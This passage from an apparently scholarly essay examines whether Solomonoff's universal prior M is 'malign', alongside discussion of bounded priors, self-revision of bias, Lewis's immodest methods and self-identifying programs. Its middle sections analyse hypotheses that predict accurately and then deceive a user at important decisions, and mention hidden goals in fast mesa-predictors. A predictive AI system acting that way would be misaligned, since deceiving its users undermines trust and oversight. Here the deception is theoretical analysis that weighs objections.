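These results bear on the common description of practical machine learners as approximations to M. Sterkenburg reports the case for this description. One can limit the steps each program in M may take, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did in 2024, and recover M as the limit grows. The approach resembles ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study standards of rationality that people cannot meet but might approach. On this view, more computing power would bring the field closer to a known ideal.

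Sterkenburg also discusses evidence from neural networks by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function of binary inputs it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, with a frequency roughly proportional to 2^(−C), where C is a complexity score based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repeated patterns. Changing the distribution from which the parameters were drawn made little difference. Mingard and colleagues noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and suggested exploring its theory of optimality further.

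Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts the comparison explains why the networks work. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so a preference for short descriptions does not by itself connect a network with M. He separates a descriptive claim, that the field is moving towards M, from a normative one, that researchers should aim for it. The descriptive claim would fit any state of the field, since every computable predictor approximates M on some universal machine. He argues that the normative advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to identify their method's bias and the data it suits.

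Complexity measured by Lempel–Ziv compression can also be far from K. A short program prints the binary digits of π, but Lempel–Ziv finds no repeated patterns that would let it compress them. A network biased towards strings that Lempel–Ziv compresses well therefore need not share M's bias towards strings with short programs.

The argument from growing resources has a further weakness: a forecast can get worse with more steps, even though the estimates of M's probabilities can only rise towards their true values. Suppose the estimates for the two possible continuations of some data are 0.01 and 0.01, then 0.01 and 0.03 with more time, and finally 0.03 and 0.03, which are the true values. The first continuation's share of the total goes from one half to one quarter and back to one half. A learner that stops at the second pair of estimates therefore uses more computing time than one that stops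 at the first, but its forecast is further from M's.

Defenders can reply that some bounded priors have guarantees. The Kt prior learns every sequence that a program generates in polynomial time, and Vovk's predictor learns a narrower class within a polynomial time limit. The reply is sound, but theorems about the classes these priors cover are what justify them, not their resemblance to M. Following Sterkenburg's advice to study a learner's particular bias would lead to the same theorems.

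## Whether hypotheses that reason about the prior can gain weight

A hypothesis that copies the learner's forecasts never gains weight. To gain weight, a hypothesis has to predict the data better than the learner's mixture does. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior M would do this by inferring who uses M and for what purpose. Their predictions could then mislead the user, so he suggested that the prior might be "malign".

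### A universe inside a short program

Suppose that in 2020 someone records bits from a camera, predicts the next bits with M, and uses the predictions to make important decisions. Christiano's intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads the camera's bits. Much of the program's length is code that locates the camera and converts its physical state into bits.

Christiano describes a rival that arrives at the same bits by another route:

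1. A short program runs a simple universe with fixed laws. M does not charge for running time, so the universe can last long enough for intelligent life to evolve and spread.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that a short program could produce their physics. They conclude that programs that simulate their universe and read bits from it have noticeable weight in M.
3. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likeliest to read. Each such part is a possible *output channel*.
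4. They look for universes where people base important decisions on a universal prior, and calculate what data those people will give it.
5. They write those data in the likeliest output channels they can control. When an important decision comes up, they write a false continuation that leads the user to act as they wish.

Christiano calls these inhabitants consequentialists, because they choose actions for their results. They are called reasoners here.

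*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, explains why the shortest program might take such a detour. Xu imagines a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has an instruction that runs quoted text as ordinary code. For nearly every task, the shortest program uses that instruction, so it bypasses any safeguards the language adds. Similarly, the shortest way to predict a complicated universe could be to simulate a simple one.

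Our own universe has output channels too. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, each hour writes a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could choose what this program writes by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but we could look for simpler channels.

Xu points out that a program that predicts correctly and then lies doesn't need extra bits for an instruction to lie, because the reasoners come up with the plan themselves. But not every civilisation would adopt the plan. If one in a thousand did, the plan would get only a thousandth of the weight of such universes, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program.

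### Choosing which data to match

The reasoners can ignore most possible data. They have nothing to gain from predicting events in a lifeless universe, or from misleading someone whose decision doesn't matter to them. Let q be the distribution of the data that people give to a universal prior when making important decisions. If x is drawn from q, then for any other predictor m,

the expected value of log₂ q(x) − log₂ m(x) is at least 0.

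So no predictor has a lower average log loss over these users than q. If the reasoners draw the sequences they write from q, their share of the mixture will tend to rise as data arrive, on average across users but not necessarily for each one.

Christiano calls the reasoners' advantage the *anthropic update*, because it comes from assuming that somebody is using the prior. If one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the reasoners save about 50 bits by ignoring the others. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that strongly favours the reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If both guesses are right, the reasoners save 30 to 40 bits.

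### The cost in bits

The bit counts in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. All three programs are assumed to match the camera's data so far.

| What the program has to specify | Simulate our universe and read the camera | Simulate a universe with reasoners | Search directly for important data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 150 | 50 | |
| Where to read the bits | 250 | 40 | |
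| That the reasoners decide to interfere | | 20 | |
| How to recognise data behind important decisions | | | 80 |
| Which of those data to match | | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **400** | **170** | **140** |

The reasoners' program takes 230 fewer bits than the direct simulation because they consider only important data, which narrows their choice of target to about 2^60 sequences. Picking out the camera from all the data in all universes would take 400 bits instead of 60, since they would need to specify our universe and the camera's position in it. That would bring their total to 510 bits. Their program takes fewer bits than the direct simulation as long as specifying the target takes fewer than 290.

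The third column is a rival program that Michael Cohen proposed in 2021. If it helps to know that the data matter to someone, a program could use that fact without any reasoners. It would search possible worlds for data behind important decisions and predict them honestly. Both programs need 60 bits to choose the target, so their relative weight depends on the remaining bits, 110 for the reasoners and 80 for the honest program. With these numbers, the honest program has about a billion times the reasoners' weight. If recognising important data took 120 bits instead of 80, the reasoners would have about a thousand times the honest program's weight.

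Christiano expects the direct search to take many bits to specify, because it has to describe the universal prior that people actually use. He thinks that in a simple programming language, even a short description of the language itself is much longer than a description of the simplest universe with life. Cohen replied that a universe with advanced life also has to support general computation, so specifying the reasoners takes a similar number of bits.

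Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the reasoners' universe, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language, and Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for reading the output. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. In allowing 8 bytes for the pattern, Xu guesses that some pattern in an eight-by-eight square would eventually produce intelligent life, which nobody has shown.

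Xu compares this with at least a megabyte of information in the observations of anyone who uses M for an important decision. That would leave about a million bytes for describing a universe whose inhabitants want to influence that decision. But the reasoners' program also has to reproduce those observations. The comparison shows that a universe with reasoners may have a short description, but not that its inhabitants can identify the right data with fewer bits than an honest program.

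### How much deception the regret bound allows

The regret bound still holds if M contains reasoners. If the 400-bit simulation predicts every camera bit with certainty, M's total log loss on the camera's data is at most 400 bits, so the reasoners can make M favour a false bit at most 400 times. Each time M gives the true bit a probability of one in a million, it loses about 20 bits, so this can happen at most 20 times. If the 140-bit honest program is also in M, these limits fall to 140 and 7.

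The bound does not restrict when the errors happen, and the reasoners would save theirs for important decisions. Commenters argued about this under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One preferred a version of M limited to programs below a certain length and running time, because it has the same kind of error bound and seems to behave sanely. Another answered that a deceptive hypothesis can predict well for any length of time and make only carefully chosen false predictions, so its errors stay well within the bound. The second commenter is right that the bound alone does not exclude such a hypothesis.

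Wyeth argues that the danger should fade over time. A hypothesis that predicts an intervention also has to specify when it will happen, which adds little complexity only if the moment has a short description. Fewer than 2^21 moments, or about two million, have descriptions of 20 bits or less, so such moments eventually become rare. Each time such a moment passes without an intervention, the hypotheses that predicted an intervention then lose weight. But complexity grows very slowly with time, so Wyeth thinks the worry could last for many years, especially around important decisions.

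### Whether the reasoners can find the output

Cohen's main objection is that the reasoners inside a hypothesis cannot deliberately control its output, however intelligent they are. He models each hypothesis as a machine with separate tapes for working and for output, and the reasoners are on the work tapes. Writing on the output tape changes nothing on the work tapes, so no experiment the reasoners do can reveal what the machine has written or which part of their world it reads. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is also an equally simple machine that writes a 0 in the same circumstance.

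He adds that reasoners who did suspect that someone was using their output would have a reason to do nothing. If anyone is still interested in their world, its output must have matched the data so far, and interfering might spoil the match.

Christiano replied that the reasoners don't need to know which machine they are in. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and they want the user to expect a 1 next. They send 01101 through some channel, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A machine that reads the frequencies as intended writes 01101. A machine with the opposite convention writes 10010. Its first bit is wrong, so it has lost all its weight by the time the user predicts the fifth bit, and the 0 it writes there doesn't affect the prediction.

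Christiano thinks the uncertainty about channels affects both the intended hypothesis and the reasoners. Very few of the ways to read bits from a simulated universe read a particular camera's files, so the intended hypothesis also needs many bits to specify its channel. The reasoners can choose the most likely channel they can control and use many channels at once. He acknowledges that the camera has some advantages, because it comes earlier in its universe's history and has fewer interesting things around it.

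The channel also doesn't need to have been in use before the reasoners evolved. A program could start reading when a certain pattern appears, or when particles collide at energies that never occur naturally. The intended hypothesis likewise has to start reading when someone switches the camera on.

Christiano's reply defeats the claim that the reasoners can have no control at all, since matching the data filters out the machines that misread them. It does not establish how many bits the channel costs. Cohen went on to estimate each part of the story:

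| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet written any output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later deceive the user | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the reasoners** | **96** | |
| An honest program searches for important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

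Neither total includes the bits needed to choose the camera from the important data. On these estimates, the honest program has about 2^66 times the weight of the reasoners.

Christiano replied that a shorter program could find the reasoners' messages. It could search many universes for patterns that only a civilisation trying to communicate would make, instead of simulating one universe and reading from a fixed place. It would not have to specify the first three items separately, and because it looks for deliberate messages, it could also avoid most of the 15 bits for the decision to send them. Cohen agreed that this would be a significant reduction. His very preliminary view was that a program that searches for such messages and one that searches for important data would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length. Christiano thought that messages would be much easier to search for,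 but nobody has written either program.

### Approximations inside approximations

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to an earlier step in the argument. The reasoners live inside a program, and no program can compute M, so they can neither use M nor simulate anyone who does. If they find simulated people making decisions with a prior, that prior must be a computable substitute for M.

Nostalgebraist concludes that the reasoners can influence M but cannot predict its forecasts well enough to use that influence. They can predict the forecasts of a practical substitute for M, but it would probably favour fast programs and so give little weight to their universe, which takes an enormous number of steps to simulate.

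They would also have trouble simulating a prior that contains their own universe, because the simulated copy would always lag behind them.

Nostalgebraist doubts that the error in the reasoners' substitute for M can be ignored, though defenders might treat it as small. If the reasoners could use M exactly, the prior inside their universe would be the same as the one outside. But an approximation contains approximate universes, whose inhabitants may have to use a coarser approximation, and so on. What happens at each level depends on the level below. If each level added an error of 1% and the errors accumulated, a hundred levels could produce an error as large as the quantity being estimated.

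Nostalgebraist compares this to the flow of air over a wing. A model with no friction seems close to one with very little, but it leaves out the thin layer of air at the surface, which is crucial for predicting the forces on the wing. He doesn't claim to know whether the nested approximations behave this way, but he objects to the argument's assumption that they don't.

### Reasoning about a search without running it

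The objection implies that anyone inside a search who could predict it well enough to steer it would make the rest of the search unnecessary. One reader replied with the example of ten experts advising a government. An expert can often guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and which mistakes the other experts are likely to make, without simulating any of them. Likewise, the reasoners might establish facts about M's forecasts without calculating the forecasts themselves.

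The same reader gave an example of nested reasoning that works despite crude approximations. A chess program must predict what its opponent will do, what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on. Some programs choose good moves even though they treat both players as moving at random beyond a certain depth. Errors at the deeper levels often have little effect on the choice of first move.

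These examples show that one can sometimes influence a search without running it, but not that the reasoners could do so accurately enough. The reasoners also get no feedback, as Christiano accepts. A chess programmer can test an approximation by playing games, but the reasoners never find out whether they influenced anyone.

Readers also discussed reflective oracles, which let programs consult the prior they belong to. One reader suspected that the reasoners' messages would then be random. If the reasoners try to contradict the oracle's prediction of their behaviour, the only consistent prediction is a random one, as in Matching Pennies. If they try to fulfil it, many predictions may be consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle gives. Another reader answered that the oracle can still provide information when several outcomes are consistent. For example, if only two of 2^100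 possible actions are consistent, it narrows the choice by 99 bits. Both readers wanted a formal model of the situation but did not have one.

Christiano imagines the user as an artificial reasoner that thinks abstractly about M and acts on its best guesses, rather than running all the programs in M. The reasoners in the simple universe would then not be running anywhere, and the user would only be thinking about what they would do. Those reasoners would have a reason to interfere only if their choices were closely enough connected to the user's conclusions about them. Christiano concedes that the whole argument would fail if no civilisation acted on such a connection.

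### What a time penalty changes

A penalty for computing time should count against a program that must run until life evolves, discovers physics and simulates other universes, so Xu suggests that a speed prior might favour other programs. However, the penalty is only the logarithm of the running time, and the intended hypothesis also simulates a universe.

To continue the invented example, suppose the direct simulation of our universe takes 2^500 steps and the reasoners' program takes 2^600. Their total penalties are then 900 and 770 bits. The reasoners' lead falls from 230 bits to 130, but it disappears only if their program takes more than 2^230 times as long as the direct simulation. The reasoners might need that much time to find their targets, but nobody has a good estimate of how long they need.

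A fixed limit on running time has a stronger effect. If it is low enough to be practical, it excludes the reasoners' universe and the full simulation of ours. The commenter under Wyeth's post who defended such limits did not mind losing that simulation, because scientists also use approximations that are fast to compute. Others worried about what would replace it, since a learner that searches all short, fast programs might settle on one that is itself a prediction method, with its own bias and possibly its own goals.

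Xu reports a related argument by Evan Hubinger. A fast program may work by searching for a neural network and then using it to predict. Finding the fastest network could take more time than that network would save, so the fastest program overall may use a slower one. That network might use its spare computation for purposes other than prediction. So a time limit removes Christiano's simulated universes but doesn't guarantee that the remaining hypotheses use their computation only to predict.

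### What each side needs

Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument because he thought M's probabilities should reflect reality, so if M gives serious weight to its data coming from a simulation, perhaps we should too. He partly changed his mind because M's probabilities are not conditioned on the data coming from a predictor's sensors. People know that anything making predictions about their universe is part of it, but M also gives weight to observations coming from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so specifying a robot's camera takes extra bits. The reasoners avoid much of that extra specification because they care only about worlds with decision makers.

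In the invented example, this is the 80 bits needed to recognise important data. If the prior had a built-in assumption that its data came from someone making important decisions, the honest search would not need those bits. The honest program would then need only 60 bits, compared with at most 170 for the reasoners.

Wyeth quotes an estimate by Dai in which the two universes have the same physics but different starting conditions. One contains the user's planet, and the other contains a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of it. The program for a simulation need not be much longer than the program for the original, because the civilisation and its technology develop from the starting conditions. Dai thinks the number of simulations would more than make up for the civilisations that never run any. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.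 A program that picks out one of them needs about 40 more bits than if there were only one, which cancels the gain from their number.

He lists several requirements. The reasoners' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve in it without detailed instructions. Life probably has to appear early, because specifying a very late time can take many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other simple universes, which is difficult if none of them can compute M. The user's universe must be computable, preferably simple, and the user must be able to reason about the reasoners.

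Xu points out that the argument needs only one simple universe to meet these conditions, if that universe is simple compared with the honest programs that predict equally well. Critics therefore have to show that all such universes together have less weight than the honest programs. They can do this with a short enough honest search, or with a reason why civilisations in simple universes would almost never interfere.

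Conflicting aims might provide such a reason, since civilisations could cancel one another's influence. Xu replies that a hundred of them could each act with a 1% chance, so that usually at most one would interfere. Users could also choose their version of the prior using an unpredictable historical detail, so that the reasoners would not know which version to target. If everyone distrusted M, nobody would use it for important decisions, so nobody would gain by influencing it. This last defence fails if a universe with vast computing power uses a close approximation to M before anyone there has thought of the danger.

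Some commenters under Wyeth's post think the problem is in how an agent makes decisions. If an agent reliably ignored what simulators wanted, they would have no reason to simulate it. The reply was that an agent has to form beliefs about its situation before it can decide anything. A malign hypothesis would seem to the agent like an ordinary belief about the effects of its actions, so the agent may not know which beliefs to ignore.

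### Developments since 2025

Wyeth now thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but he guesses that M is probably not malign in practice. He leaves open whether any approximation a robot could use would have the same problem. No proof has settled the argument, and the estimates in bits are still informal guesses.

In the self-referential mixtures that Meulemans et al. and Kusum studied, reasoners could consult the prior they want to influence, so they would not need the nested approximations that worry nostalgebraist. But the existence of such a mixture does not show that any civilisation inside it would want to influence the prior, or that its messages would be non-random.

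Kusum's bound also suggests a limit on what the reasoners could achieve, although this is an inference from the theorem and not a published result. Suppose a short rule could recognise when the reasoners lie and correct the forecasts at those moments. If the rule's length plus the constant in the bound came to 60 bits, at most 60 such lies could make the mixture favour the wrong bit. To deceive the user more often, the reasoners would have to lie at moments that no short rule could pick out. Targeting those moments would take many bits, because moments with longer descriptions take more bits to target.

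## Whether a learner can test or revise its own bias

The reasoners in Christiano's argument study M to exploit it. A learner could also study its own prior to improve it. It would have to compare its bias with alternatives, and any method of comparison has a bias too.

### A prior over priors

A learner can question its bias by holding two biases at once. Suppose bias A gives probability 0.9 to "the next bit repeats the last" and bias B gives it 0.5. The learner starts with a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, then sees four bits in a row, each different from the one before.

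| Non-repeats seen | Weight of A | Weight of B | Forecast of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 73.5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.51 |

The four non-repeats have probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 under A and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under B. Multiplying each by its starting weight makes A's share 0.00009 out of 0.00634, or about 1.4%.

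The learner updates the weights in a mixture in the ordinary way, with biases in place of hypotheses. Anyone who knew the starting weights could have filled in the whole table before the first bit arrived, even though the learner seems to have found out that its bias was wrong and dropped it.

The two levels also collapse into one. Suppose A and B are themselves mixtures of the same hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, with weights aᵢ in A and bᵢ in B. The learner's prior is then

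0.9·(a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + …) + 0.1·(b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …) = (0.9a₁ + 0.1b₁)μ₁ + (0.9a₂ + 0.1b₂)μ₂ + …

If a learner gives prior A a weight of 0.9 and prior B a weight of 0.1, a hypothesis with weight 1/2 under A and 1/10 under B has a combined weight of 0.46. A second learner that starts with the combined weights, without representing A or B, makes the same forecasts on every possible sequence. A prior over priors over priors reduces to a single prior in the same way.

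So the learner has revised its forecasts by a rule it had from the start, and that rule can only shift weight among the biases in the pool. Suppose the bits go on alternating forever. B's weight approaches 1, the forecast approaches one half, and the learner loses about one bit per symbol. A bias that gave a repeat probability 0.1 would lose only 0.15 bits per symbol, but it is not in the pool. Someone could add it by hand, though the revision would then come from outside the learner. If a program adds it, Putnam's argument applies to the learner and the program together.

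### Whether data can settle the choice of machine

A learner that uses M might try to revise its choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short. It could give half its weight to the prior based on U and half to the prior based on V. The result is again a universal prior, based on a third machine that reads one bit and then imitates either U or V, depending on that bit.

The data can shift these weights only so far. If U needs a prefix of c bits to imitate V, then for every string x,

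M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M_V(x),

and a similar bound holds in the other direction. If both prefixes are 10 bits long, even odds between the machines can never move beyond 1,024 to 1, however much data arrives. The odds between A and B had no such limit, because each non-repeat multiplied them by five. With 1,000-bit prefixes, the limit on the odds is too high to matter, but a learner that used only the worse machine could lose 1,000 bits more than one that used only the better.

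Sterkenburg notes that for two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as strings get longer. If each machine can simulate the other with a 1,000-bit prefix, the complexities per bit of a million-bit string differ by at most 0.001. But for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Their total log losses always stay within a constant of each other, but each prior can keep making better forecasts than the other at different steps.

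### What "its own simplicity criterion" refers to

Solomonoff's definition appears to favor short programs, because fair coin tosses produce a given short program more often than a given long one. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg proved that one can define the same priors without fair tosses.

Suppose the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9. Ten 1s in a row then have a probability of about 0.35, and three 0s have a probability of 0.001, so a ten-bit program can be much more likely than a three-bit one. Yet for every universal machine fed with fair tosses, some other universal machine fed with these biased tosses gives each string exactly the same probability as the first machine does. This *representation theorem* covers every computable source of input that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, provided that the source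 gives positive probability to the codes the universal machine uses.

The proof treats a universal machine as a mixture of hypotheses. The machine first reads a code that names another machine, then passes the rest of the input to it. The code's probability is the weight of the hypothesis that the named machine represents. When the input comes from a new source, Sterkenburg chooses new codes whose probabilities add up to the old weights, and adjusts each named machine so that its output probabilities stay the same.

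The new list of machines might not contain a universal one, and then the combined machine might not be universal either. Kleene's recursion theorem solves this problem by guaranteeing that a chosen universal machine would produce exactly the probabilities required at some position in the list. Sterkenburg can therefore insert it at that position without changing the prior.

The weights can also change without changing the prior. The hypotheses in M include a blend of all of them, in which hypothesis νᵢ has weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of its number in the list. Suppose M gives this blend a weight of 0.01. We can remove that weight and add 0.01·2^(−K(i)) to the weight of each νᵢ, including the blend, without changing any string's probability. Sterkenburg also shows how to write the same prior with computable weights. Most hypotheses then have tiny weights that depend on their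 position in an arbitrary list, and one specially constructed hypothesis accounts for the rest of the prior. Hutter had argued that weights of 2^(−K) are the best choice for a universal mixture. Sterkenburg replies that this gives no reason to prefer one universal prior, since every universal prior can be written with weights at least as large, up to a constant factor.

It is therefore unclear what a learner would be testing if it tested "its own simplicity criterion". The criterion might be the lengths of programs on the machine that defines the prior, or the weights in a particular mixture. But many machines and mixtures define the same prior, and they all give the same forecasts, so no data can favour one over another. The criterion might instead be −log₂ M(x), which the prior does determine. But this only restates the prior in bits, and by this measure every learner prefers simplicity,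 whatever its prior.

Sterkenburg concludes that the theorem weakens the link between M and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, to the extent that the link depends on fair coin tosses. The choice of machine still matters, because changing the source generally changes the prior unless we also change the machine to compensate. A learner with a definite program, such as a logical inductor with its formula for traders' weights, can identify its criterion by quoting the program, but data can test the criterion only through the forecasts it leads to.

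### Methods that recommend themselves

A learner could ignore simplicity and ask only how accurate its forecasts will be, but it would have to estimate that accuracy with its own inductive method. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. Such rankings don't help a reader who doesn't already know which magazine to trust.

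Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If a method estimates that a rival is more accurate, anyone who trusts the method should switch to that rival. Lewis therefore considers immodesty necessary for stable trust. He does not consider it sufficient, and cites the philosopher Stephen Barker's example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

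How much the requirement excludes depends on how we measure accuracy. Lewis applied it to Carnap's family of inductive methods. A method in this family adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible kinds, and uses the resulting proportions as its probabilities for the kind of the next object. With two kinds, λ = 2 is Laplace's rule. With λ = 0, a person who has seen one black raven is certain the next will be black.

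Lewis proved, using the average squared error of estimated frequencies as the measure, that exactly one of these methods is immodest for any sample. Suppose the universe contains ten objects and nobody has observed any of them. By Lewis's equations, the method with value λ recommends the one with value 9λ/(10 + λ). Laplace's rule recommends λ = 1.5, which recommends about 1.17, which recommends about 0.95, and so on towards 0. Only λ = 0 recommends itself. The same is true after any sample of objects that are all of one kind.

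Under the original measure of accuracy, λ = 0 is sometimes the only immodest method. Lewis thought it plainly unreasonable to trust λ = 0, so he preferred to reject the measure rather than the requirement of immodesty. The philosopher Stephen Spielman suggested that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis reports Spielman's proof that every method in the family is then immodest on any evidence, so the requirement no longer excludes any of them.

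Every learner scored by log loss has the same problem, because it expects its own total loss to be at least as low as any rival's. This is true even of a learner with the opposite bias. After k 1s in n bits, a *counter-inductive* rule gives the next bit a probability of (n − k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, which is the probability Laplace's rule gives to a 0. Both rules then receive ten 1s in a row.

| | Laplace's rule | Counter-inductive rule |
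|---|---|---|
| Forecast of another 1 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Expected loss on the next bit by its own estimate | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Expected loss on the next bit by the other rule's estimate | 3.30 bits | 3.30 bits |
| Actual loss on the ten 1s | 3.5 bits | 25.3 bits |

Both rules are immodest, and each one's predictions imply that the other will do much worse. They differ only in their records, but a better record is a reason to use a rule only if we expect rules that have done well to keep doing well.

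### Using a mind to examine itself

Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) addresses how anyone can justify expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow when each justification seems to need another. Evidence alone does not settle such questions, because the same evidence can change forecasts in opposite directions. For example, if three of the first nine balls drawn from an urn are red, someone who initially considered every proportion of red equally likely gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. Someone who thinks the urn started with ten red and ten white balls gives it a 7/11 chance, because seven of the remaining eleven balls would be red.

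He then imagines minds that consider simple theories less likely to be true and frequent events less likely to happen again. When asked why they keep using priors that always fail, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" The same reasoning follows from the counter-inductive rule. Suppose it guessed 0 each time in the run of ten 1s and failed all ten times. Applying the rule to this record gives the next guess an 11/12 chance of success, which agrees with its forecast of the next bit.

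Yudkowsky sees no way to examine a mind without using a mind. He recommends questioning every principle, including Occam's razor, with all one's current abilities. If a principle fails, one should change it and look again with the improved principles.

He distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The two claims support each other, but there is no plausible way that writing them down would make them match the facts. Trust in simplicity does have a plausible connection to the facts, since natural selection would quickly have eliminated minds that reasoned the opposite way. He considers the objection that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after making their beliefs consistent, and replies that evolution did not generate ours at random.

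A counter-inductive mind could accept that selection has always eliminated minds like it and conclude that selection will probably favour them next. In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky concedes that an argument for Occam's razor that relies on Occam's razor is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects the razor.

His advice works better as a policy for revision than as a reply to such a mind, because self-examination can produce an unfavourable result. If Laplace's rule has failed on ten out of ten guesses, applying it to that record gives the next guess a 1/12 chance of success, which is a reason to try another rule. The counter-inductive rule gives a reason to change only when it works. On the sequence 010101…, it is right whenever it favours one bit over the other, yet after ten such successes, applying it to its own record gives the next guess a 1/12 chance of success. The policy therefore helps a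 mind that already learns from failure and can make other minds worse.

A learner with infinitely many hypotheses can't completely reverse the preference for simplicity. Its weights must sum to at most 1, so no more than a thousand hypotheses can have weights of 1/1,000 or more, and the weights can't keep increasing with length. But a prior could favour longer programs up to a million bits and shorter ones after that. If it still gave every hypothesis in M some weight, its regret against each would be bounded, though the bound could be enormous for a simple hypothesis. The counter-inductive rule does worse, because its loss per bit keeps growing on an endless run of 1s.

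### Learning to rely on simplicity

The philosopher Goldstick argues that a learner cannot start with no preference for simplicity and discover from experience that simple theories work. Such a discovery would remove the circularity, but according to Goldstick, all inductive inference relies on simplicity, so only learners who already rely on it can learn to do so. David Hume similarly argued that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because every argument from experience assumes that it will.

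For example, suppose simple theories have passed a hundred tests. One hypothesis is that they will always pass. Another is that they pass the first hundred tests and fail every test after that. Both fit the record, so the record does not change the ratio of their weights. A learner that started by favoring the first hypothesis 1,024 to 1 still does, and a learner that started with the opposite ratio still favors the second. The next test can refute one of the two, but if simple theories pass it, the hypothesis that they pass the first hundred and one tests and then always fail fits the record as well as the first hypothesis does.

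By the same argument, a learner with the opposite bias could not have learned its distrust of simplicity from experience either. But a learner can still refine a preference it already has. For example, a learner with a weak preference for simplicity can find out which of two programming languages gives shorter descriptions of its data, within the limits on choosing a machine, just as the earlier learner moved from A to B. Goldstick accepts that we can reasonably ask whether reliance on simplicity is warranted, but says that in practice everyone relies on it. He also asks what the world must be like for that reliance to succeed so often.

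### Programs that identify their own rule

A learner that cannot justify its bias might still find out what its bias is. The self-printing Python program shown earlier can print its own text because it contains a template for that text. In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that instead has to infer its text from its behaviour. They call it a *gauguine*, after the painter Paul Gauguin.

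The gauguine receives a list of its past guesses about its own source code, which is empty at first. It considers candidate programs generated by a built-in grammar, which specifies how to assemble programs and how likely each one is. For each candidate, it calculates the probability that the candidate would have made all the guesses on the list, with each guess based only on the earlier ones. It then draws one program from the updated distribution and adds it to the list as a new guess, without feedback on whether any guess is correct.

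Past guesses are informative because some candidates predict them more narrowly than others. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, someone draws the king, queen, king and jack of clubs from a hidden pile, replacing the card each time. Each draw had a probability of 1/3 if the pile holds only the face cards of clubs, and 1/12 if it holds all the face cards. The four draws therefore favour the narrower hypothesis by 256 to 1, which more than makes up for its longer description.

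The gauguine's first guess is usually a program that ignores the list and picks a program at random from the grammar. That program is short, and there are no past guesses yet to count as evidence against it. Another candidate always makes the same correct guess, but the gauguine rejects it as soon as two of its own guesses differ. A third candidate takes account of past guesses, but treats each one as if it had come from an empty list. The gauguine considers this candidate more likely than the true program for about the first seven guesses. The true program usually becomes the most likely candidate around the tenth guess. Chandra and colleagues ran the test 100 times and found that the gauguine almost always identified itself within 15 guesses.

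They reply to the charge of circularity by distinguishing a program from its execution. Each run of the gauguine creates a new fact about what the gauguine does, which it can learn from as it would from any other observation. This is a good answer, and it applies to other learners too, since a record of past forecasts is evidence about the rule that produced them.

However, the gauguine starts with its grammar rather than inferring it. Chandra and colleagues say that inferring the grammar would take much more computation and would require a grammar of possible grammars. They follow the philosopher Jerry Fodor in arguing that this regress has to end with something built in. They also argue that the grammar doesn't make the task trivial, since it covers many kinds of program and gives the gauguine itself only a minuscule initial probability. But the correct guess includes an instruction that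 calls the grammar by name, so the gauguine works out how it updates its beliefs while taking its prior for granted. It also learns only what its rule is, so a counter-inductive program that identified itself correctly would have no more reason to change than before.

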